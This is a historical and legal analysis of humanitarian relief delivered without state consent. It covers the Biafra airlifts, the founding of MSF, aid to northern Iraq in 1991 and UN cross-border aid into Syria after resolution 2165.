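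The churches made 5,314 flights and delivered 60,324 tonnes of aid, according to former MSF president Rony Brauman in *Dangerous liaisons*, citing the Scandinavian churches' own report. That is about 95 tonnes a day, whereas relief agencies thought Biafra needed 500. At half a kilogram per person per day, 95 tonnes would feed 190,000 people, and perhaps seven million lived in the enclave. But milk and dried fish supplemented local yams and cassava, so the supplies probably helped many more than 190,000.

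Omaka counts sixteen deaths among Joint Church Aid's crews and other personnel and says that Nigerian air attacks caused none of them, although the attacks destroyed five aircraft. George Washington University's *Joint Church Aid (JCA) Forms* says that 25 Joint Church Aid pilots died. Flying low at night into a dark, narrow strip was dangerous even without the bombs. In September 1969 a church plane hit trees on its approach to Uli, killing all five people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing C-97G Stratofreighter N52676, Friday 26 September 1969*.

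The churches flew in relief without Nigeria's permission, but they needed Biafra's permission to work there. The Biafran authorities required foreign relief workers to have entry permits, banned relief agencies from using radio transmitters, and sometimes took their trucks for the army.

### The Red Cross tries to work with both sides

The ICRC wanted the consent of both sides and had great difficulty getting it. Nigeria accepted relief for Biafra in principle but insisted on controlling what went in and how, to show that the region was still Nigerian. The Biafrans set their own conditions to assert their independence. The ICRC nevertheless began a regular airlift from the island of Fernando Po in September 1968 (Desgrandchamps, 2012, *'Organising the unpredictable'*). Omaka writes that the Nigerian government had approved the ICRC's operations, but Desgrandchamps describes the government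 as tolerating the flights because it had weak air defences and because public opinion was putting pressure on Britain, its main Western supporter.

| | Joint Church Aid | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Main base | São Tomé | Fernando Po, and later also Dahomey (now Benin) |
| Aid flown into Biafra | About 60,000 tonnes | About 20,000 tonnes |
| Aid to areas Nigeria had retaken | None through the airlift | About 80,000 tonnes |
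| End of flights | January 1970, when Biafra surrendered | June 1969 |

The tonnages come from a later article by the same historian, Desgrandchamps, in *Biafra*. The ICRC went to great lengths to be impartial. It sent four times as much aid to the government's side of the front, where it could use ships and trucks, as to the Biafran side. At the end of 1968 it also stopped its head of operations, Auguste Lindt, from moving the airlift to Gabon, because arms for Biafra left from there too.

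None of this saved the operation. Many Nigerian officers believed that relief was keeping the rebellion alive, and in mid-1969 the government arrested Lindt and declared him unwelcome. On the night of 5–6 June a Nigerian fighter shot down a Swedish Red Cross DC-7 carrying relief supplies to Uli. *Ceremony of Tribute* (ICRC, 1969) records that all four crew members died. Omaka thinks that Nigeria's military ruler, General Yakubu Gowon, gave the order under pressure from his commanders. The government had a partial excuse, because many of the planes carrying arms to Biafra were of the same types as the relief planes, a point quoted in George Washington University's *Red Cross Ceases Air Deliveries to Aid Biafra*.

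The ICRC stopped its airlift and never managed to restart it, although its medical teams stayed. The Nigerian Red Cross objected to the grounding, according to Mageli's *Feed the hungry*. The churches cut back to 120 flights that June, but they had never depended on Nigeria's agreement and soon recovered, reaching their highest monthly total of 545 flights in December. After Biafra surrendered in January 1970, Nigeria banned the organisations that had taken part in the airlifts, so their experienced staff could not help the people they had been feeding.

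### Whether the airlift prolonged the war

Pérouse de Montclos, a political scientist, argues in *Humanitarian Aid and the Biafra War* (2009) that Biafra had lost the war militarily when Port Harcourt fell in May 1968. He argues that the airlift fed people but also kept Biafra going for another twenty months, which prolonged the war that was starving them.

The best evidence concerns the foreign currency that relief work brought to the Biafran government. Biafra could not export anything, and its currency was worthless abroad. Relief agencies and missions had to buy Biafran pounds to pay for local food and other costs, which gave the government foreign currency it could spend on weapons. A 1969 estimate puts this income at £4.3 million, compared with £2 million from the French secret service and just under £1 million from Igbos and sympathisers elsewhere. The Biafran leader, Odumegwu Ojukwu,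 said that what the churches spent on yams and garri, a cassava meal, was his government's only income. Critics also often mention landing fees at Uli, but the 1969 estimate doesn't list them separately.

Pérouse de Montclos also cites an estimate that 15 percent of $250 million in humanitarian aid was spent on military items. That would be $37.5 million, whereas £4.3 million was only about $10 million at the time. The larger figure may include money that Biafra's supporters raised abroad and never passed to a relief agency. That figure should not be held against the airlift without evidence that the airlift brought in the money.

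The evidence about arms flights is more mixed. Weapons and food arrived at the same airstrip, Uli, at first on the same planes. The churches agreed to enlarge the strip, while the ICRC refused. Carl Gustaf von Rosen, a Swedish count who ran the churches' flights for a time in 1968, returned in 1969 to rebuild Biafra's air force. But the writer Dan Jacobs pointed out that arms planes kept landing when the relief flights stopped for a while, so they did not need the relief planes as cover, though this does not address the argument about money.

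Both governments blocked alternatives to the night flights. Nigeria first rejected a land corridor for relief, then agreed to one. Ojukwu accepted it, then changed his mind, saying Nigerian troops would use the road to attack. He also feared that food passing through Nigeria might be poisoned. He proposed a river route to Oguta instead, but Nigeria refused because Oguta was about eight miles from Uli, and protecting the route would also have protected the airstrip there. Nigeria also offered to allow daytime flights if it could inspect them in Lagos. Ojukwu's fear of an attack was reasonable, but he was also defending his claim to run an independent state, and Biafra's propaganda made heavy use of the famine.

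In *Famine Crimes* (1997), Alex de Waal, a British researcher on famine, admired the courage and logistics of the Biafra airlift but concluded that most humanitarian aid in Africa was useless or harmful and should stop. He argued that rulers prevent famine when they would lose power by allowing it, and that foreign relief takes away this pressure. Ojukwu's government fits the argument fairly well, since foreigners took over much of the work of feeding its people while it kept fighting.

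Hunger probably would not have made Ojukwu surrender. Before the airlift expanded in September 1968, relief agencies estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people were dying every day. Those figures may be too high, but Biafra's leaders had seen mass starvation that summer and had not given up. The British government argued that the quickest way to save lives was to let Nigeria win. In 1968 the churches had reason to doubt this, because many Igbos had been killed in 1966. The argument was easier to believe after January 1970, when Nigeria declared an amnesty and no massacre of the Igbos followed.

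It is also hard to separate the effect of food from that of French weapons. France began secretly sending arms in the autumn of 1968, at about the time the airlifts grew, and Brauman credits both with helping the Biafrans to recover. Relief probably helped Biafra hold out longer, mainly by bringing in foreign currency. The claim that it caused more deaths than it prevented requires much stronger evidence, because it assumes that Biafra's leaders would have surrendered quickly without it. In the last months of the war, the World Council of Churches, one of the airlift's main backers, began to question whether the churches should keep supplying Biafra without challenging its leaders' conditions.

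### How Médecins Sans Frontières began

According to the usual story, French doctors working for the Red Cross in Biafra saw a genocide, rebelled against the ICRC's rule of silence, and founded MSF to speak out. Kouchner later wrote that the idea began around a table in a hospital duty room in Biafra in October 1968 (Maillard 2008, *1968-2008 : le Biafra ou le sens de l'humanitaire*).

Kouchner campaigned in the press after he came home and set up a committee against genocide in Biafra, but his early articles and interviews were fairly mild about the Red Cross. Desgrandchamps, working from the ICRC's archives, found that the organization tolerated and even welcomed the French volunteers' statements about its relief work. It had more trouble with public attacks on the Nigerian government.

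MSF was founded in December 1971, almost two years after the war. Its founders included doctors who had been in Biafra and a group connected with the medical journal *Tonus* that wanted to help after natural disasters, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essor de la médecine humanitaire* (2021). An early attempt to send doctors to Nicaragua after the 1972 earthquake failed, according to George Washington University's *Médcins sans Frontières (Doctors without Borders) is founded in Paris*. Brauman says that MSF did not practise public witness until the founders left. They split from the organisation in 1979, and Kouchner's group then created Médecins du Monde.

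Biafra hired a Geneva public relations firm, Markpress, to promote the claim of genocide, and Brauman says that the French government, which supported the secession, paid the firm's fees. The doctors may have been sincere, but their testimony was useful to the French government. Kouchner accuses critics like Brauman of rewriting history. Brauman isn't neutral either, since he led the wing of MSF that prevailed over Kouchner's, but the archives support his view that the break with the Red Cross was limited.

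### Undeclared missions in Afghanistan and Ethiopia

MSF's work in Afghanistan was closer to the legend. The Soviet Union invaded in December 1979, and the government it installed in Kabul did not allow Western charities into rebel areas. From 1980 MSF and other French medical groups sent small teams over the mountains from Pakistan, often on foot with guerrilla supply caravans. Pakistan officially closed the border to foreigners but usually let the teams through, and local commanders decided where they could work. The doctors ran the clinics themselves, so while they were there they could see who received treatment.

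Soviet aircraft bombed several of these clinics. In 1983 a court in Kabul sentenced Philippe Augoyard, a captured French doctor from Aide Médicale Internationale, to eight years in prison, but the government released him within months. The guerrillas' protection was unreliable, and MSF pulled out in 1990 after gunmen killed one of its staff. Pérouse de Montclos adds that Peshawar, the Pakistani city from which much of the aid was sent, also supplied the fighters.

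Food aid to rebel-held Eritrea and Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, was a much larger operation. The Ethiopian government opposed it, but Sudan let it cross the border. A group of church agencies, the Emergency Relief Desk, brought food through Sudan from 1981 and gave it to relief organisations linked to the two main rebel movements. Their trucks drove at night to avoid Ethiopian jets. The agencies had few foreigners in the rebel-held areas, so they relied on the rebels' distribution records and on visits by outside monitors.

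During the famine of 1984–85 too little food came this way, and about 200,000 Tigrayans walked to Sudan to find some. The checks were also open to abuse. In 2010 former Tigrayan rebels told the BBC that their movement had tricked aid agencies, in one case by having a fighter pose as a grain merchant, and spent the agencies' money on weapons. Others involved denied it, and the BBC later apologised for implying that money from the Band Aid charity had bought arms. De Waal judged the rebels' relief work much more favourably than most foreign aid, because the movements depended on the support of the farmers they were feeding. That made them less likely to let the farmers starve, but it also meant relief strengthened one side in the war.

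### The right to interfere and the UN resolutions

These missions relied on secrecy and on a neighbour's tolerance. Kouchner wanted a firmer basis for them, and he and the law professor Mario Bettati developed the idea of a *droit d'ingérence*, a right to interfere. Their 1987 book called it a duty. They argued that when people are dying and a government keeps help away, sovereignty should not prevent outsiders from reaching them. CEREMS's *Le droit d'ingérence humanitaire* (2025) objects that the idea is vague about who holds the right. A charity that sends a doctor over a mountain is very different from a state that sends its army. According to Maillard, Kouchner thought states should put the idea into practice. He joined the French government in 1988, and that year France took the idea to the UN General Assembly.

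The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 43/131 on 8 December 1988. It declared that leaving victims of natural disasters "and similar emergency situations" without aid threatened human life and offended human dignity. It recognised the work of private organisations and invited states in need to make that work easier, since access to victims was essential. But it reaffirmed the affected state's sovereignty and its primary role in starting, organising, coordinating and carrying out aid on its own territory.

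Resolution 45/100 of 14 December 1990 added the idea of temporary relief corridors, which the affected government would help to set up. It too reaffirmed sovereignty. Both resolutions were recommendations, so a government could refuse a corridor without breaching either, and neither would have authorised the flights to Uli. Bettati himself acknowledged in 1991 that "ingérence" was not a defined legal concept.

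The French campaign brought the issue of access to victims to the UN, and private charities could now cite a resolution when asking a government to let them in. The Security Council went further in April 1991, when it insisted that Iraq admit relief organisations.

Many former colonies distrusted the idea of aid without consent. Nigeria had been independent for only seven years when the war began. Gowon told foreign observers that relief organisations should drop their "racist overtones" and the attitude of the "whiteman's burden", and quietly support local efforts instead. Desgrandchamps reports that the Nigerian press and public largely welcomed the measures against the foreign agencies, partly because Western relief workers had paid little attention to Nigerians. Pérouse de Montclos traces the problem back to the French expedition to Lebanon in 1860 and to colonisers who said they had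 come to Africa to end the slave trade. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries at the UN, formally rejected any "right" of humanitarian intervention.

This history is a good reason not to let powerful states decide for themselves when they may enter weaker ones, but it is a weaker defence of the blockade, because the people going hungry in Biafra had lived under colonial rule too. The Nigerian Red Cross objected to the grounding of the relief flights, which shows that not all Nigerians saw the airlift as an insult.

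Brauman shares the worry about powerful states. At a colloquium published by Fondation Res Publica (2023), he called humanitarian interference "the right of the strongest", because only a strong state can force its way into another country, and it is unlikely to accept the same treatment itself. Under his influence, MSF came to prefer negotiating with governments over the practical conditions of its work, even when others accused those governments of genocide, as they did Sudan's over Darfur.

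## Relief under military protection: northern Iraq in 1991

In April 1991 American, British, French and other troops entered northern Iraq without the Iraqi government's consent, to protect Kurdish refugees and the aid they needed. Unlike the churches that flew food into Biafra, which were unarmed, the troops brought fighter jets and ordered the Iraqi army to keep away. By early June nearly all the refugees on the Turkish border had left the mountain camps. The Kurdish region that took shape under the troops' protection still exists.

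### From the uprising to a closed border

A US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in February 1991. President George H. W. Bush had publicly suggested that Iraqis force their ruler, Saddam Hussein, to step aside. Shiites in the south rebelled, and Kurds in the north followed in mid-March. Kurdish fighters took several cities, including the oil centre of Kirkuk, but could not hold them against the elite Republican Guard and its helicopters. The Kurds remembered that the army had killed about 5,000 civilians with poison gas in Halabja in 1988, and the people of whole cities fled, as Malanczuk (1991) recounts in *The Kurdish Crisis and Allied Intervention*.

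About 400,000 people reached the mountains along the Turkish border and another 1.3 million went to Iran, according to the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1991). Majid Abdullah, a 30-year-old deserter from Kirkuk who had gone to Iran, told the reporter Michael Kelly that his neighbours had rebelled partly because they expected American help (*Michael Kelly Reports Terrible Conditions of Kurdish Refugees in Iran*).

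Turkey, which has a large Kurdish minority of its own, turned refugees back at the border. Refugee law forbids states to return people to persecution, but on a narrow reading this protects only people who have already entered the country. MERIP's *The False Promise of Operation Provide Comfort* (1992) attributes much of the tragedy to this gap. If Turkey had let the refugees down to lower ground, relief organisations could have fed them there with Turkey's consent alone. Instead, hundreds of thousands of people were stuck on cold slopes that trucks could hardly reach. American planes began dropping supplies on 7 April, but air drops could not provide latrines or a clean water supply.

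### What resolution 688 said

On 2 April France asked the UN Security Council to protect the Kurds. China, the Soviet Union and the United States objected that this would draw the Council into countries' internal affairs. Three days later, after letters from Turkey, Iran and France and heavy press coverage, the Council adopted resolution 688 by ten votes to three. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against it, and China and India abstained.

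In resolution 688 (1991), the UN Security Council condemned Iraq's repression of civilians, "the consequences of which threaten international peace and security in the region". The Council thus identified the threat to peace as the flow of refugees and the incursions across borders, not the repression itself. This wording got around Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. The Council recalled that article in the resolution's preamble.

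The Council demanded that Iraq end the repression immediately. It insisted that Iraq "allow immediate access" by international humanitarian organisations to everyone in need in all parts of the country. It asked the Secretary-General to use all the resources at his disposal to help the refugees, and appealed to member states to contribute.

The resolution did not authorise anyone to use force, send troops, set up a safe area or close Iraq's airspace. It did not mention Chapter VII, the part of the Charter under which the Council can order enforcement, and it reaffirmed Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Unlike resolution 2165, which later replaced Syria's consent, it left Iraq's consent necessary, because Iraq still had to "allow" relief organisations access.

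### The safe area and the UN guards

Britain proposed protected enclaves for the Kurds inside Iraq, and European leaders endorsed the idea on 8 April. The White House said the same day that it had no position. But on 10 April the United States ordered Iraq to stop all military activity north of the 36th parallel, which runs south of Mosul but north of Kirkuk, and threatened to use force if anyone interfered with relief. Troops began moving into northern Iraq on 17 April, in what the Americans called Operation Provide Comfort.

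At its height the force had more than 13,000 soldiers. They occupied a zone that stretched about 100 kilometres along the border and 60 kilometres south, and kept Iraqi forces out. The American relief specialist Fred Cuny had promised to get the Kurds home within two months, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Iraq (1991)*. He directed the building of a tent city to house them on the way home.

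Iraq agreed to a separate UN relief operation on 18 April, a day after the troops began to arrive. In a letter of 21 April, it called the allied camps an "unfounded attack" on its sovereignty and asked the UN to take them over. But it added that it had not hindered the troops, because it did not oppose humanitarian aid to its citizens. Iraq had an interest in saying this because it could not have driven the troops out, and the statement falls well short of consent.

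The allies wanted a UN police force to take over from them, but Iraq rejected this on 9 May. Later that month it accepted up to 500 UN guards, some of whom could carry pistols supplied by Iraq. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, described the guards as "human witnesses", not police, and said their presence would reassure people. Many Kurds were not reassured, and the Kurdish leader Jalal Talabani accused Pérez de Cuéllar of caring more about Iraqi sovereignty than about genocide.

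Dohuk, a city of 380,000 before the exodus, lay just outside the occupied zone. On 22 May Iraq agreed to pull its army back 10 kilometres south of the city and to withdraw its special police. Allied personnel could enter to help restore public services. The last allied soldiers left Iraq in mid-July.

### The legal arguments

The three main allies gave somewhat different justifications. Bush said the camps were consistent with resolution 688. French officials presented the resolution as a step towards a right to interfere, for which Kouchner had long campaigned. The British Foreign Office acknowledged in 1992 that the UN had not specifically mandated the operation, and relied instead on a customary right to intervene in cases of extreme humanitarian need.

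Britain described the resolution more accurately. But it relied on a right that, as Malanczuk points out, most international lawyers rejected, mainly because strong states could abuse it. The United States avoided claiming any such right by reading much more into the resolution than the Council had agreed to.

The allies still had reasons to cite resolution 688. The Council had called the refugee crisis a threat to international peace, so Iraq could no longer dismiss it as purely domestic. The Council had also asked every member state to contribute to relief. The allies did not go back for explicit permission, probably because they would not have got it. Malanczuk thinks China would most likely have vetoed anything stronger than a formal censure.

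China's delegate said that he supported relief through the Secretary-General, but that the Council should not act on a state's internal affairs. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, doubted that anyone could impose enclaves on Iraq, and said on 17 April that foreign troops would need Iraq's permission. Other UN members warned that deploying the troops set a precedent that every state had reason to fear.

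The American lawyer Oscar Schachter made a better case for the allies than they made themselves. He argued that the coalition's war had helped to cause the uprising, which gave it some responsibility for protecting civilians from the army's revenge. The troops also stayed only briefly and did not impose a new political system. Malanczuk accepts that these points are relevant but finds no exception for them in the Charter's ban on force. He adds that the same responsibility would have extended to the Shiites in the south, whom the coalition did not protect. The doubters seem right about the law at the time, but few of them proposed another way to bring 400,000 people down from the mountains.

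### Deaths in the mountain camps

The CDC report uses death counts from the main border camps and a census of returning refugees. MSF teams and US Army Special Forces recorded deaths in the camps from as early as 11 April, but the counts were incomplete in camps that had no fixed burial site. In May, researchers took a census of 17,863 refugees returning through a transit camp at Zakho in northern Iraq to estimate how many people had died since 29 March.

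| Period in 1991 | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Relief and return |
|---|---|---|
| 4–18 April | 4.0 to 10.4 in three camps | Air drops begin; Special Forces reach the camps in the second week of April |
| 13–26 April | 5.7 (census) | Troops enter Iraq; food and shelter improve |
| 27 April–10 May | 2.2 (census) | Refugees begin to go home in early May |
| 3–9 May | Below 2 in four camps | Return continues |

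The normal death rate in Iraq was about 0.2 per 10,000 people per day, and specialists in refugee health treat anything above 1 as an emergency. Over the whole period, the census found 169 deaths per 10,000 people. If the same proportion died among all 400,000 refugees on the Turkish border, there were at least 6,700 deaths, of which about 500 would have happened anyway. Children under five accounted for 63 percent of the deaths, and 74 percent of deaths involved diarrhoea, dehydration or malnutrition. Two camps had cholera.

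Other figures were much higher. According to *Operation Provide Comfort*, a US military study, American officials said that 13,000 people had died, and newspapers had reported nearly 2,000 deaths a day. At the census's peak rate, about 230 people a day would have died in the border camps. The true toll was probably above 6,700, because the census leaves out families with no survivors and covers only one transit camp. But the peak rate would have to be almost nine times as high to match the newspapers' figure.

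Nearly half of the deaths in the census happened between 13 and 26 April, when aid was already arriving. The Los Angeles Times' *Kurdish Children Still Dying Despite Aid From West* (1991), published on 26 April, helps to explain why. The supply effort had largely met the need for food and shelter, but many camps were short of water and none had adequate sanitation. The refugees had been fairly well fed before they fled, and contaminated water was a greater danger to their children than hunger.

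Death rates then fell by more than half. If the peak rate had lasted another two weeks among 400,000 people, about 2,000 more would have died. CDC credits relief workers and soldiers who provided food, shelter and clean water, which is plausible given the causes of death. But there was no comparison group, and the rate might have fallen somewhat without any help because the weather was getting warmer and many of the weakest infants had already died.

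Much of the fall came before or just as people started to leave the camps, so the safe area can't have caused most of it. Soldiers saved lives in the mountains mainly by moving supplies and organising camps, which did not require them to occupy Iraqi territory. The occupation mattered more later, because it gave people somewhere to go before summer made the sanitation worse.

### Return, and the people left out

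The refugees returned very quickly, and by 6 June only about 10,000 remained in the border camps. The troops were probably the main reason, but not the only one. *The Gulf 5 million and counting*, a UN account, dates the start of mass return from the UN's agreement with Baghdad. On 24 April Talabani also announced that Saddam had agreed in principle to Kurdish autonomy. Refugees were also returning from Iran, although nobody had offered them a zone guarded by foreign soldiers.

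Iran had taken in about three times as many refugees as had gathered on the Turkish border. It complained that the UN was channelling aid through Turkey, though it also opposed safe havens near its own border. American troops withdrew from southern Iraq on 8 May. Two days later the head of the UN relief programme, Sadruddin Aga Khan, complained that the West had stopped paying attention to Shiite refugees. In June Iran appealed for protection for Shiites in the southern marshes, saying at least 500,000 were trapped there. The allies banned Iraqi flights over the south in August 1992, but never set up a safe area on the ground there.

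In the north, allied aircraft based at Incirlik in Turkey kept patrolling after the soldiers left. Fighting broke out again between the Kurds and the army, and one clash caused 500 casualties, according to Brookings' *Imperfect allies and non-state actors*. Iraq withdrew its forces in October 1991, which let the Kurds set up an autonomous region, as MERIP's *The Demise of Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes. But Western relief organisations reported that the government was blocking food and petrol to make the Kurds accept its terms for autonomy. The air patrols could not prevent this, and they did not stop Iraqi tanks from entering the Kurdish city of Arbil in 1996, at the invitation of one Kurdish party that was fighting another. That December the US military evacuated several thousand Kurds.

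The allies had described the operation as temporary, but it led to twelve years of air patrols because the flight ban lasted until the American invasion of 2003. The region continued to exist after the patrols ended, and Iraq's 2005 constitution recognised its autonomy. Jüde (2017) considers the Kurds' attempt to build a de facto state "quite successful", especially compared with the rest of Iraq.

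### Favourable conditions and the threat of force

Conditions for armed relief have rarely been so good. Iraq's army could still crush the lightly armed Kurds, but it had just lost a war to the coalition and would not risk another. American forces were already in the region and could fly from Incirlik air base. Turkey let them use its territory because it wanted the refugees to go home, and this shared interest probably mattered as much as sympathy for the Kurds.

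Later operations lacked some of these advantages. In Bosnia from 1992, UN soldiers escorted aid during a war in which no side had yet been defeated, and they often had to negotiate passage through checkpoints. In December 1992 the Security Council explicitly authorised the use of force to protect relief in Somalia. Somalia had no functioning government that could refuse consent, but it also had no single army for foreign troops to deter, and by the following summer they were fighting a Somali militia.

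The allies in northern Iraq did little fighting, and the relief was ordinary: food, tents, vaccines and rehydration salts. But the Iraqi army stayed out of the zone because it expected the allies to shoot if it did not. The operation therefore relied on a threat of force, which neither necessity nor countermeasures could have excused. It also helped to end the Iraqi government's control of the region, a much greater loss of territory than any air drop or truck route would cause.

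The operation may have been the best choice available once Turkey had closed its border, but it has to be justified as a limited military intervention, with the risk of war that this involves. The 500 UN guards fit the idea of nonviolent aid much better, since they came with Iraq's agreement and could not have fought its army. It is doubtful that they could have protected anyone on their own, and this was never tested because allied aircraft were still at Incirlik.

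## The Security Council's authorisation of aid into Syria

In July 2014 the UN Security Council allowed UN agencies to bring relief into Syria through four named border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. No foreign troops took part, unlike in northern Iraq in 1991. The UN had to notify the government of each shipment and have its own monitors check the cargo. The permission was temporary, and the Council kept renewing it for nine years.

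### The demand that came first

By early 2014, after three years of civil war, opposition groups held much of northern Syria and several of its border crossings. On 22 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2139, which demanded that all parties, "in particular the Syrian authorities", promptly allow the UN and its partners to deliver aid across front lines and borders. The Council said it intended to take "further steps" if they did not comply, though Russia's delegate warned that sanctions would not follow automatically, according to UN Press' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2139 (2014) to Ease Aid Delivery* (2014).

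In March the UN asked Syria to open more crossings, which it thought would allow aid to reach over a million people. The government refused because it would not let aid use crossings it did not control. It did approve two convoys, totalling 114 trucks, through Qamishli in the north-east.

Deliveries inside the country also got worse. In early May the government introduced a new procedure for sealing aid trucks, which many checkpoint guards did not understand, and at least 150 trucks got stuck. By 12 May the World Food Programme had sent out food for only 22 percent of the people it meant to feed that month, compared with 47 percent at the same point in April. These figures come from Ban Ki-moon's *Report of the Secretary-General on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2139* (2014), in which he told the Council that Syria was breaking humanitarian law by "arbitrarily withholding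 consent" for the crossings, and that resolution 2139 had "yet to make a meaningful difference" to millions of people in need.

### Notice in place of consent

In February 2014 the Security Council passed a resolution demanding that Syria allow humanitarian access. On 14 July, *Resolution 2165 (2014)* authorised UN agencies and their partners to use four border crossings into Syria, "with notification to the Syrian authorities". Bab al-Hawa and Bab al-Salam led from Turkey, Ramtha from Jordan and Ya'rubiyah from Iraq. Both resolutions passed unanimously.

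The change of wording mattered because UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, as the Council reminded them in the preamble. Syria could still complain about a convoy, but its refusal no longer made the convoy unlawful. This was the stronger resolution that the UN had said in April it would need if Syria did not agree.

The Council's permission covered only UN agencies and their partners, and lasted only 180 days. It did not authorise the use of force, and the monitors needed the consent of the neighbouring countries where they worked.

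The Council also authorised "routes across conflict lines" on the same terms, but this changed little. The UN still asked the Syrian authorities to approve every cross-line delivery, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Review of United Nations cross-border operations* (2018). A convoy from Damascus has to pass army checkpoints, where soldiers can stop it whatever the Council has decided. There were no government soldiers at Bab al-Hawa. The authorisation therefore worked best where the government had already lost control of the border.

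The authorisation did not make the routes safe either. Shelling near the Turkish border stopped UN deliveries for ten days in January 2018, and in 2016 an attack on a Jordanian border post halted them at Ramtha for five weeks.

### A truck from Turkey to Idlib

To send food to Idlib, the main opposition-held province in the north-west, an agency first listed the load in its shipment plan. Three days before departure, the UN's transport coordinators sent the plan to OCHA. Two days before departure, a UN official in Damascus gave the Syrian government a diplomatic note with the expected date, the border crossing, the goods, the number of trucks, the agency that owned them and the district they were going to.

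On the day of a shipment, Turkish trucks took the food to a UN hub at Reyhanlı, near Bab al-Hawa. Workers moved it onto Syrian trucks while UN monitors compared it with the paperwork and checked packages at random. The monitors watched Turkish customs officers seal the trucks, then accompanied the convoy to the border to make sure nobody reopened them. After the trucks crossed, the UN sent Damascus a second note confirming that the cargo was humanitarian. The hubs could handle about 100 trucks a day, according to the Logistics Cluster, the UN-led group that coordinates transport for aid agencies.

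The monitors went no further than the border. The trucks continued to a local charity's warehouse inside Syria, where the charity and contractors hired by the UN confirmed what had arrived. The contractors also watched the food being handed out and took photographs stamped with the time and place. The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, put a code on its items and scanned it at the warehouse and again when a family received them. Many packages carried a telephone number for complaints.

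The border checks were cheap, with 41 staff and an annual budget of $3.5 million in 2018, and they seem to have worked. António Guterres, Ban's successor, reported in *United Nations humanitarian operations in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021) that 47,498 trucks had entered the north-west by November 2021 and that the monitors had found only humanitarian goods in them. Although the UN was reporting on its own work, this is fairly strong evidence that its trucks were not carrying weapons.

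The evidence about who ended up with the food is much weaker. Guterres acknowledged that the UN was managing the operation from a distance, and that part of the area was under a local authority "widely believed" to have close ties to a listed terrorist group. The group was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist organisation that had once belonged to al-Qaeda.

### Cross-border and cross-line deliveries

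Most of the aid came through one crossing. The truckloads in the table are from the 2018 review.

| Crossing | From | UN truckloads, July 2014–April 2018 | End of Council authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bab al-Hawa | Turkey | 13,682 | July 2023 |
| Ramtha | Jordan | 4,480 | January 2020 |
| Bab al-Salam | Turkey | 2,054 | July 2020 |
| Ya'rubiyah | Iraq | 22 | January 2020 |

In early 2018 the UN sent food across the borders for an average of 887,000 people a month. By 2023 some 2.7 million people a month were receiving some form of aid this way, out of 4.1 million in need in the north-west, according to REACH's *Cross-border aid mechanism to Northwest Syria in limbo* (2023).

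Aid sent from government-held territory reached far fewer people in areas outside government control than aid sent across the border. In June 2018 convoys from inside Syria brought supplies for 218,500 people in hard-to-reach places, while UN cross-border deliveries helped more than 800,000. The figure for the convoys overstates their reach outside government control, because the army had recently retaken several of the towns they visited, including Duma and Rastan. In 2017 more than 600,000 medical items were removed from the convoys inside Syria, whereas the UN could send surgical supplies from Turkey without asking permission.

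In 2017 the UN made only about a fifth of humanitarian cross-border deliveries into Syria. Private charities brought in the rest, mostly as commercial cargo or through the Turkish Red Crescent, and had been doing so before resolution 2165. But UN agencies could buy and move food on a scale that few charities could match.

The 2018 review credits the operation with supporting 82 hospitals and says there were few reports of malnutrition in the areas it served. The review can't show how much of this was due to the UN, because the charities were also bringing in a lot of aid.

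### Fewer crossings and shorter renewals

The Council renewed the authorisation for a year each December from 2014 to 2018. Some members began to abstain in 2017, and by the end of 2019 renewals had become contentious. In January 2020 the Council dropped Ramtha and Ya'rubiyah and reauthorised the other two crossings for only six months.

The next renewal, in July 2020, took five votes. Two Russian drafts did not get enough support, and Russia and China vetoed two drafts from Belgium and Germany (Landgren, Redhal and colleagues, *The Demise of the Syria Cross-Border Aid Mechanism*, 2023). The fifth draft passed and authorised only the Bab al-Hawa crossing, for one year. In 2021 the Council renewed the authorisation for six months, with a further six to follow a report from the Secretary-General. It approved six-month renewals in July 2022 and January 2023.

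The cuts to authorised crossings did less damage than might be expected from the number of crossings lost. The army's offensive in the south in 2018 had already halted deliveries from Jordan, and Ya'rubiyah, the only authorised crossing into the north-east, had carried only 22 truckloads by that spring. Total traffic grew. UN truckloads averaged about 440 a month up to April 2018, but more than 1,000 a month came through Bab al-Hawa alone in the year to June 2021, according to Global Issues' *UN officials appeal for extension of lifesaving cross-border aid operations into Syria* (2021). The greater harm was that millions of people now depended on one road, and on a Council vote every six or twelve months.

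Russia could have ended the arrangement at any renewal. Landgren and colleagues think it suited Russia and Syria to keep Bab al-Hawa open, because each negotiation let them complain about Western sanctions and press for more cross-line aid and for repairs to public services.

### Russia's and China's case

Russia and China regarded the arrangement as an exception that had outlived its purpose. In July 2023 Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called it an "obvious violation" of Syria's sovereignty that had been "permissible five to seven years ago". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called it an "expedient, temporary arrangement" and wanted cross-line aid to replace it gradually. The *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2023) reproduces the official record of both speeches.

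The Council meant its authorisation of cross-border aid to be temporary, and the first one lasted only 180 days. By 2023 the Syrian government had regained most of the country. But it did not hold Idlib, where the need was greater than ever, so the original reason for using the Bab al-Hawa crossing remained.

Nebenzia also argued that the aid supplied terrorists, and that Western governments paid for repairs only in areas outside the government's control while their sanctions strangled the rest of Syria. The second complaint had some force as an argument for helping more people elsewhere in Syria, but closing a crossing into Idlib would not have done that.

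Russia and China made a more practical argument about cross-line aid, saying that armed groups in Idlib were obstructing convoys from government territory. Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, complained that the UN had failed to get a single convoy through in six months. If armed groups were obstructing convoys, the government was not the only obstacle to cross-line aid, but that was a poor reason to close the cross-border route, which worked. The UN official David Carden said in The Jordan Times' *UN urges extension of cross-border Syria aid mechanism* that there was "no substitute in size and scope" for it.

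### The earthquake of February 2023

On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey and northern Syria. It killed more than 4,500 people in north-west Syria and damaged or destroyed the homes of about 855,000, as Lederer (2023) reported in *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey*.

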